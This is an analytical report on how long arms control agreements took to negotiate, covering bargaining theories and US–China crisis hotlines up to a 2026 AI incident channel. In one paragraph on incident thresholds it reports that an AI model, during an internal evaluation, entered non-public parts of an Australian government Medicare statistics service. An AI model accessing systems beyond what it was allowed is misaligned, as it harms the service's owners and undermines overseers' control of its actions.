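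The measure also has a more basic limit for forecasting, because it could miss every stalled case described above. Washington and Moscow eventually ratified the threshold treaty, both legislatures approved START II, and the memorandum on the warning centre never needed ratification. A forecaster would learn more from the number of years between signature and operation.

The team sees the same gap opening in AI governance, where governments issued non-binding declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. They also cite an assessment that found companies kept, on average, 53 per cent of their voluntary AI commitments to the White House. The comparison is loose, because a declaration has no ratification stage at which to stall. The warning centre is a closer parallel, because the two governments had a binding agreement and failed to carry it out.

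A second team at the same event, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements have no oversight mechanism, and they regard such agreements as fragile. The 1988 agreement on missile notifications suggests that an agreement can last with light oversight, since it provides only for consultations and has lasted for 38 years. But it requires little of either side, and each can observe many of the other's launches for itself.

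The database also has the second selection effect, because it includes only proposals that became agreements. Governments may accept strict verification only when they already intend to ratify, in which case strict treaties would look easier to ratify than they are. The database leaves out proposals that failed over inspections, as Open Skies did, which would help correct that impression. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* project is also developing data on negotiations, which could add some of the talks that ended without a text, but would still miss proposals that never led to talks.

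## How long the agreements took and what made them quick

Reference lists of arms control agreements, such as those of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, give the dates of signature and entry into force, but these don't show how long an agreement took because the work starts before signature. The five quick agreements were signed between eight days and more than eight years after they were first officially proposed, but all within about seven months of the opening of the talks that produced them.

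### From proposal to operation

The table below uses the start dates that histories of each agreement usually give. "Decisive talks" means the negotiations that produced the final text. For the nuclear initiatives of 1991, the row covers the time from Bush's speech to Gorbachev's reply.

| Agreement | First official proposal to signature | Decisive talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Signature to operation |
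|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 190 days, from 12 December 1962 | 72 days, from 9 April 1963 | Same day | 71 days |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 8 years 3 months, from May 1955 | 21 days, from 15 July 1963 | 66 days | 66 days |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 4 years 1 month, from 16 April 1968 | About 7 months, from mid-October 1971 | Same day | Same day |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (first exchange) | 8 days, from 27 September 1991 | No talks | None | US bombers left alert on 28 September 1991; US dismantling ended in 2003 |
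| Moscow Treaty | 192 days, from 13 November 2001 | About 4 months, from January 2002 | 373 days | Never; New START replaced it before its limit applied |
| SALT I, for comparison | About 8 years, from the 1964 freeze proposal | About 30 months, from November 1969 | 130 days | 130 days |

The last row represents the large treaties. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the two forces were hard to compare. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967 but was fitting its existing ones with several warheads each. The Soviet Union went from around 1,000 land-based missiles to around 1,500 during the talks, so the negotiators were trying to balance forces that kept changing.

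The starting date for SALT I is debatable too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the failed 1964 talks on a missile freeze as an earlier attempt at a similar agreement, which is where the eight-year figure comes from.

### How the start point changes the ranking

The test ban was the slowest of the five agreements counting from the first proposal, but the quickest of the four that had talks counting from the decisive talks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was the slowest by that second measure. The Hotline and the Moscow Treaty took almost the same time from proposal to signature, but the Hotline memorandum bound both governments immediately, according to the State Department's *Direct communications link* (1963), while the treaty took another year and eight days to become binding.

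The median of the five also depends on the starting point. It is 192 days from the first proposal and 72 days from the decisive talks, if the initiatives count as eight days in both lists. A forecaster who mixed the two measures could even make SALT I look quicker than the Incidents at Sea Agreement, by comparing the 30 months of SALT talks with the 49 months between Washington's first proposal of naval talks and the agreement.

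The usual start dates are also inconsistent. Histories date the test ban from a Soviet disarmament plan that included it only as part of a package, but they date the Hotline from the first American paper to propose the link separately. If package proposals count, the Hotline took at least 14 months, measured from the American disarmament outline of 1962. It took 21 months if the start is September 1961, when, according to Atomic Archive, Kennedy proposed an international commission to study risks including "failure of communication". It took nine years if the start is 1954, the year to which PNND, a network of legislators working on disarmament, traces the idea and drafts.

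The test ban took less time if we exclude proposals that tied it to other measures. The treaty was signed four years and four months after Eisenhower offered an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and 343 days after the Western draft of August 1962, the first to cover exactly the three environments in the final treaty.

Counting from the decisive talks has a different weakness, because nobody knows which talks are decisive until they succeed. A forecaster who saw the test-ban talks open in Geneva in October 1958 would reasonably have started counting then, and would have waited four years and nine months for a signature. The 21-day figure leaves out that period because the Geneva talks failed. Anyone who applies it to current talks assumes that those talks will succeed.

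### Seven possible causes

Writers have proposed several causes for the speed of these agreements, and the table shows which of seven were present in each case. It includes SALT I, a slow negotiation, because any cause also present there can't by itself explain why the others were quick.

| Possible cause | Hotline | Test ban | Incidents at Sea | Nuclear initiatives | Moscow Treaty | SALT I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
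| A recent crisis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier groundwork | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| No new inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little given up | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| No Senate vote | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A summit deadline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders' direct interest | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

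Recent crises contributed to some of the quick agreements. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about both agreements of 1963. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* calls it the first impetus towards true nuclear arms control, and Miller argues that it made a link between leaders, an idea at least four years old, suddenly appealing and feasible. The Moscow coup of August 1991 prompted George H. W. Bush's initiative. But the collisions and the bomber crash of 1967 and 1968 did not lead the Soviet navy to negotiate. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came two months before George W. Bush announced his warhead cuts, but they were not a crisis between Washington and Moscow.

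Even after the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow took 114 days to accept the Hotline. A crisis can also wreck an agreement, as the U-2 shootdown did in 1960. Crises seem to help governments take up ideas they already have, but they don't necessarily shorten the talks.

*Enemies in Agreement*, a dissertation on arms control between adversaries, argues that changes of leader and public unrest within a country make agreements more likely because they make a new foreign policy possible. This fits the Soviet Union in 1991 very well, but it does not fit the agreements of 1963, since Kennedy and Khrushchev were in office before, during and after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

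**Earlier groundwork.** Every agreement built on earlier work. The Hotline negotiators had drafts from 1962, the test ban negotiators had a text that had gone through five versions, and the Moscow Treaty relied on START. The Incidents at Sea Agreement built on the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. Preparation for the nuclear initiatives took place mostly within each government. But the slower SALT I also had plenty of groundwork, including intensive research into how to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory, so groundwork does not distinguish quick agreements from slow ones.

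The need for a Senate vote did not slow the negotiations, since the test ban had the shortest talks of all, but it did delay entry into force. The three agreements that did not go to the Senate took effect immediately, while the test ban took effect 66 days after signature and the Moscow Treaty 373 days after. Part of the Moscow Treaty's delay came from the Russian parliament, which voted ten weeks after the Senate.

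A president may also have to make concessions to win votes. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that presidents with a dovish reputation struggle to make a credible case for arms cuts, and can overcome this by offering well-informed legislators something in return for their endorsement. Kennedy made a similar bargain, though with the Joint Chiefs rather than legislators, when he promised more underground tests. George W. Bush, whom few senators suspected of being soft on Russia, won unanimous approval without any comparable concession.

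Only two of the five agreements had a summit deadline. Evidence from trade talks suggests that deadlines work when missing them has serious consequences. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) reports that negotiators in world trade rounds largely ignored the deadlines they set themselves. In the Kennedy Round, they made the key concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, they let even that kind of deadline pass.

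The May 2002 Moscow summit probably hurried the Russian concession on counting warheads, which came only weeks earlier. The effect of the 1972 summit is less clear. It may have hurried the second round of naval talks, but the two navies already had a provisional understanding, so it may also have led officials to hold the signing for Nixon's visit. SALT I was concluded at the same summit a day later, after talks four times as long, so the summit date explains when the two negotiations ended better than it explains how long they took.

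**The leaders' interest.** Leaders themselves pushed four of the five agreements, and the two navies largely ran the fifth. In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) partly blames a lack of high-level interest for the failure of the very long East–West talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe.

Leaders can overrule reluctant officials, as Bush did in September 1991, but their attention alone does not resolve a large disagreement. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev spent two days discussing the abolition of nuclear weapons, with few advisers and no agreed agenda. They came close to a deal but left without one because Reagan would not bargain away his missile defence programme.

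None of the five cases involved inspections, and each side gave up little, though there is some doubt about how much each gave up in the test ban and the nuclear initiatives. The definition of a narrow agreement includes both features, so finding them in every case is weaker evidence that they made the agreements quick than it seems.

Both sides checked SALT I with their own satellites, which further weakens the case for inspections. Even "little given up" partly fits SALT I. Fearon cites the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom as arguing that US–Soviet arms agreements did not dramatically change either side's weapons policy. The missile-warning centre agreed in 2000 met both conditions and needed no Senate vote, but it never opened.

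The two sides wanted very different versions of SALT I, which was mostly not true of the quick agreements. The Hotline's negotiators had little to disagree about except the cost, which they split nearly evenly. In 1963 and 1972 the negotiators dropped the point on which they were furthest apart. The Moscow Treaty let each country count warheads in its own way. In 1991 neither leader needed the other to agree to a text.

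### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's theory explains why that gap matters. Earlier theorists of cooperation concentrated on cheating and argued that states can keep an agreement if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepts this but points out that the two states must first agree on terms. If they expect the agreement to last, better terms will benefit them for years, so each has more reason to wait for the other to give in, which delays the agreement.

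His model has two stages. In the first, two states choose between two deals. Either deal is better for both than none, but each state prefers a different one and holds out in the hope that the other will concede, even though each month without an agreement hurts both. In the second stage, the states carry out the deal, and each can gain briefly by cheating before the other notices and retaliates.

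Let *x* be what one state gets each year from the deal it prefers, and *y* what it gets from the other deal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the yearly costs to the two states of having no agreement, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

The first row below is Fearon's own example, in which the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year. The other rows show the results of his formula with different values.

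| Gap between the deals (*x* − *y*) | Yearly cost of no agreement, each side | Discount rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10% | About 2 months |
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 24 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 60 months |

Cutting the gap to a fifth of its size shortens the wait from a year to about two months. Halving the discount rate, so that the states care more about the future, doubles the wait. When going without an agreement does them less harm, the states can hold out much longer. These are the longest average waits possible in the model for each set of values. In its other solutions, one side gives way sooner.

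The history of the test ban is much like this. Washington and Moscow held out for several years over the number of inspections, then settled in ten days once the treaty no longer depended on that number. Fearon also quotes a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, predicted that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely. Dulles concluded that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished", and he was prepared to pay for an arms race because he expected better terms later.

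The Moscow Treaty also fits the model's prediction that the state with less to lose from having no agreement gets its way. Bush was ready to make his cuts without a treaty, while Putin wanted a binding text, and Russia gave way on counting warheads.

The theory's prediction that longer-lasting agreements take longer to negotiate fits these cases less well. The Hotline memorandum and the test ban have no end date, yet their decisive talks were among the shortest. SALT I's freeze on missile launchers was to last only five years, but it took 30 months to negotiate. Its companion treaty on missile defences had no end date, which may explain part of the delay, but planned duration alone would still put these cases in the wrong order. The size of the gap between the deals each side prefers explains the order better, because a long future gives neither side a reason to hold out if those deals are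 nearly the same.

A forecaster could reason in a circle by inferring from the speed of the talks that the gap between the two sides was small, then using the small gap to explain the speed. Avoiding this requires evidence about the gap from before the talks ended. Such evidence exists for the Moscow Treaty, because both presidents had publicly named their warhead ranges before the negotiators met. The evidence is reasonable for the Hotline, because both governments had put similar clauses in their disarmament drafts. It is weak for the Incidents at Sea talks, because what survives about Soviet aims comes mostly from Americans.

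Fearon acknowledges that the model allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can usually split the difference. In models where negotiators can do so freely and know each other's costs, they agree at once, however much they value the future. When each side can only guess at the other's costs, the theory makes no single prediction. Fearon also lists reasons for delay besides holding out, such as complicated subjects, scientific disagreements and the time it takes to build support at home.

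### What inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely limit their weapons, given that an arms race costs both sides money. They argue that fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state could prove its good faith by allowing inspections. But a team checking a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore allow enough inspection to reveal cheating without exposing weaknesses the other side could exploit, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

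Agreements without inspections are possible when each side can watch the other well enough by itself. How well it must watch depends on what a cheat would gain. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

(*λ* + *τ*[1 − *λ*]) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

*λ* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the agreement compared with having none, *G* is what the cheating side gains if the effort succeeds, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected net gain from the effort.

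Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If a cheating side would gain 20 from success, the agreement holds even if the other side never detects an effort in progress. If it would gain 50, the other side needs a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort in each period. If it would gain 110, detection must be certain, and satellites and spies seldom make it so.

This suggests that "no new inspections" and "little given up" are closely connected and should not count as two separate causes. When countries give up little in an agreement, they gain little by cheating, so neither side needs inspectors. The test ban needed no inspectors for a different reason, which is that atmospheric tests were easy to detect, even though a country could have gained something by cheating. Fearon calls the treaty "self-enforcing" because either country could spot such a test and resume its own.

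Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of arms races, which they estimate account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections of its aircraft and army partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq after 1991, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated it would have learned how to reach him.

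The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiating inspections, which a narrow agreement avoids, can delay a treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. In the second round, which began in 1985, the two sides agreed to narrower checks. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Arguments about inspection still held up the treaty after the negotiators had settled most of the other terms.

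The theory explains which agreements are possible better than it explains how long they take. On Coe and Vaynman's account, satellites had made SALT I possible by the time its talks opened, but the two sides still needed 30 months to agree on terms. Fearon finds that the main obstacle in those talks was bargaining over numbers, not enforcement. The theory also explains little about the Hotline or the rules for ships at sea, which did not limit weapons.

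### What five cases cannot establish

With seven possible causes and only five cases, many combinations of causes fit equally well. The cases are also not fully independent, because the same two leaders concluded the Hotline and the test ban in the same summer, after the same crisis. Counting that crisis twice exaggerates the evidence that crises speed up agreement. Fearon doubts that the effect he predicts would show up in a small set of cases, because too much else varies between them.

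The table of causes also omits a plausible eighth, that relations between the two governments were improving each time. The Congressional Research Service reports that talks on strategic weapons sped up as the Cold War ended and slowed again in the 1990s over missile defence and other disputes. Better relations would help explain why agreements cluster in certain years, but not why some took weeks and others years, since SALT I and the Incidents at Sea Agreement belong to the same thaw. This explanation also risks hindsight bias, because historians recognise a thaw partly by the agreements signed during it.

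Five cases also give a poor idea of the extremes. Even if the next narrow agreement came from the same process as these five, it would have a one-in-six chance of taking longer than the slowest of them. That is the most favourable assumption, because it ignores the selection effect.

Kreps's larger dataset, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Because it includes proposals that were never concluded, it can help show how many led to nothing, but its dates do not show how long negotiations took. Her 2018 article of the same title argues that fear of cheating pushes states towards more binding agreements, but that these are also riskier to be locked into. The unwritten bargain of 1991 left both sides exposed to cheating but did not lock them in, because either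 could drop it.

Nelson's dataset is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it covers 43 negotiations and agreements, including failures. She finds that governments agree more quickly and easily when their goals are modest, which supports the pattern in the five cases. She also finds that the resulting agreements tend to be less durable than wide-ranging ones. However, the Hotline has worked since 1963, while Russia withdrew in 2023 from her main example of a durable treaty, the one on conventional forces in Europe. Her finding about speed is therefore safer to use than her finding about durability, at least for agreements that require as little of each side as the Hotline does.

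## US–China agreements on crisis contacts and AI

Since 1998 the United States and China have concluded several small agreements on talking to each other in a crisis. American officials have often found it easier to get China to sign these agreements than to use them, because Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in several crises. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel, five days after the United States proposed it to Chinese negotiators. By early December they had published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

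### The agreements of 1998 to 2014

| Agreement | What it set up | Opening step | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular meetings of officers on safety at sea and in the air | The presidents' announcement of October 1997 | January 1998 |
| Leaders' hotline | A secure telephone line between the presidents | Talks after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996 | April 1998 |
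| Defence telephone link | A line between the two defence ministries | American proposals in the early 2000s | February 2008 |
| Two memoranda on military conduct | Notice of major military activities, and rules for ships and aircraft that meet | Xi Jinping's suggestion to Barack Obama, June 2013 | 2014 |

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) is the most useful history of these agreements. Freeman and McFarland, who both worked on China at the U.S. Institute of Peace, show that the two governments often negotiated a new channel after a period of tension. The leaders' hotline came about two years after the confrontation over Taiwan. The 2014 memoranda came after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the army and Beijing walked out of a working group on cybersecurity.

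Even the defence telephone link took several years. The 2014 memoranda, which were not binding, took at most a year and a half. The maritime agreement looks quickest, at about three months, but only because the presidents had already settled the principle when they announced it.

The maritime agreement contained no rules of conduct, unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972. The United States and China added some in 2014 and extended them to encounters between aircraft in 2015. They also added video calls to the defence link in 2015 and opened a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. The cybercrime hotline is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, but Freeman and McFarland describe no use of it.

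### Calls that went unanswered

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government called the bombing an accident. China suspended military contacts, and President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take a call from President Clinton, although the leaders' hotline had been set up about a year earlier.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. Freeman and McFarland instead write that in 2001 China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. China's response was clearly delayed in 2001, but it is uncertain whether the hotline failed, because the ambassador's call was not a hotline call.

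The defence link has a mixed record. In the autumn of 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to start a crisis with China before the election. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach the Chinese military. In February 2023, Austin tried the link after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in American airspace, but his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, refused the call. The Chinese Defence Ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

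After Pelosi's visit in 2022, China also cancelled the regular talks between regional commanders and on defence policy, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. According to Karson and Koh, China never formally suspended the defence link, but these cancellations made it useless in practice. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the maritime meetings resumed the following April.

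It is harder to say whether the 2014 rules changed conduct. The US Defense Department said in October 2023 that it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. China would dispute what makes an intercept risky, but the count gives little reason to think the rules restrained Chinese pilots.

The defence link is also slow. Karson and Koh report that each side must give 48 hours' notice before a call, so the link would be of little use to an official trying to explain a cyberattack already under way.

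### Why Beijing distrusts the channels

Washington sees a hotline or a code of conduct as a way to calm a crisis. Freeman and McFarland take their title from an argument they attribute to Chinese leaders, who compare such agreements to a seatbelt for a speeding driver because making American patrols near China safer encourages more of them. Agreeing to rules for these encounters would also seem to accept that the Americans have a right to be there.

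They give several other reasons. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick telephone call might give that chance away. Hu Bo of Peking University argues China can't be as open as the United States because it is the weaker military power. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing prioritizes building and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassuring others. Chinese officials also tend to think crisis channels distract from the "root cause" of instability, which they see as Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its core interests.

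The last reason is that lower-level Chinese officials have little authority to make decisions, and one who spoke directly to a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

These explanations are hard to separate because most of them predict the same silence. The contrast between 2020 and 2023 helps a little. In 2020, Chinese officials took Milley's call when they feared an American attack and wanted to know what Washington intended. This suggests they will use a channel when they need information, even if they ignore it when only the Americans want to talk. Freeman and McFarland add that unofficial contacts had already carried China's worries to the Pentagon, so the link did not succeed alone.

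Another, simpler explanation for some of the silence is protest. In 1999, 2022 and 2023, an American action had just angered Beijing, and refusing a call is an easy way to show displeasure. The Defence Ministry's remark about the proper atmosphere fits this well. The cases are also few, and people remember an unanswered call in a crisis better than a routine one that went through.

The seatbelt objection is weaker for AI, because a warning about a malfunctioning model would not make American patrols near China any safer. But a Chinese official who received such a warning at night would still have to wait for the leadership before replying. Freeman and McFarland mention a possible remedy, a text line on which a junior official could confirm receipt without giving an answer.

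The US and Chinese militaries are still negotiating. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Ten months later they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the memorandum is part of the same project, the negotiations are moving at about the usual speed.

### Two results in 2024

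When they met in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. On 14 May 2024, officials from the US National Security Council and State Department met in Geneva with a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and no joint text. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no new commitments and held no second round before Biden left office.

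The second result came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would make that decision. The words appeared in the White House's summary of the Lima meeting, and neither president signed anything. The pledge was a political commitment that did not define human control or include any means of verification. It required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to hand the decision to a machine.

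### From a promised protocol to an alert system

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would begin discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

That estimate was too optimistic. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) was still reporting arguments for the talks, including former American officials' view that Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses. The two sides held what China's commerce ministry calls their first AI dialogue in late September, about four months after the summit. By then the main American proposal was an alert system rather than a protocol on keeping models out of the wrong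 hands.

Bessent presented the proposed AI incident alert system on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters, where he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent called the system a channel for communication and did not present it as anything like a treaty.

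Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China had long wanted to renegotiate those controls, so leaving them out removed the most obvious obstacle to a quick result, but it also gave China nothing on the subject it cared about most.

The Chinese side did not reply immediately. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they covered AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and Stanciuc noted that the Chinese account did not mention the American proposal. Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and by the end of the visit both governments had accepted an incident channel in principle.

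### The two statements of September

The two governments announced the result separately. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI as the seventh item.

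| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The two texts match so closely that officials must have settled the wording together. Both record an agreement to establish a channel, so neither is evidence that one existed on that day. Neither text is signed or contains legal obligations. In the terms used for the older agreements, the agreement is a political commitment to create a confidence-building measure.

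According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. Either Beijing had not agreed to the name or it saw no need to use it. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

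The governments also differ in where they place the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the September talks took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The foreign ministry lists the AI dialogue separately from trade. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks in Geneva. If trade officials stay in charge of the dialogue, a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current tariff truce lasts only into January 2027.

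On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but he stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump, by contrast, opposed global rules that might constrain the technology at the Shenzhen summit in November, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The disagreement over global rules need not stop the two governments from running an alert line, but it makes a broader accord harder.

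ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, judged that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. That is fair, although an AI incident channel was more than the Geneva talks had produced.

### What the governments have not settled

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, offers an explanation for why the September texts had so little detail. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists those questions: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.

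The commentary also argues that the mechanism can't remain a verbal promise and needs binding requirements, whereas Bessent had presented the channel as a way to communicate. If the commentary reflects the official Chinese position, which is uncertain, the two sides want different kinds of channel. An alert line that either government may use at its discretion needs little negotiation, but a duty to report within a deadline, with consequences for failing to report, would need much more.

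Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

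China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and for careful management of differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The details about AI all come from Bessent. The Chinese government had not publicly confirmed his agenda for November, so testing and human control were subjects the US expected to discuss, but the two sides had not yet agreed on them.

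A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described what the public statements still lacked.

Neither government has named an office to staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it for the United States, but does not test AI models or run a crisis centre. On the Chinese side, the trade negotiators, the foreign ministry and the internet regulator could each claim the job. The channel would be less useful if it were staffed by diplomats who could not understand a technical warning or engineers who had no authority to answer one.

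The threshold "serious enough to be a national security event" leaves the government that has to report an incident to decide most of what counts as one. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have treated the entry as an American intrusion, while American officials might have considered it a company's testing error, too minor to report.

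Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models. That leaves out some cases, such as a group in a third country using a Chinese model that anyone can download. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and Karson and Koh point out that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting reports of AI incidents at home. An alert might therefore depend on whether a company tells its own government in time.

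No public document requires a government that receives an alert to reply, share information or hold back from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Because past calls have gone unanswered, this is the most important gap. A one-way warning would still be useful, but a sender that got no reply wouldn't know whether anyone with authority had read it.

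### Shenzhen and the November deadline

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the mood was warm but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

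The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) adds that he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

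That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and news reports of it are based on Bessent's remarks to CNBC. According to EconoTimes, Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but as reported, Xi was speaking about AI in general and did not mention military decisions.

The Shenzhen understanding is therefore wider than the Lima pledge of 2024 but much less firm. It would cover all military decisions made with AI, while the Lima pledge covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is still involved in the decision. The Lima pledge also had a published wording that Washington could later cite. The Shenzhen understanding has only one official's description on television, so it should not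 count in a forecast that requires a published text.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later, five days after the presidents had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the dialogue as due that month. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would "advance" the dialogue, so officials could present the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. A separate session of experts would be better evidence of progress, because somebody has to work out the definitions and deadlines that the negotiators put off in September.

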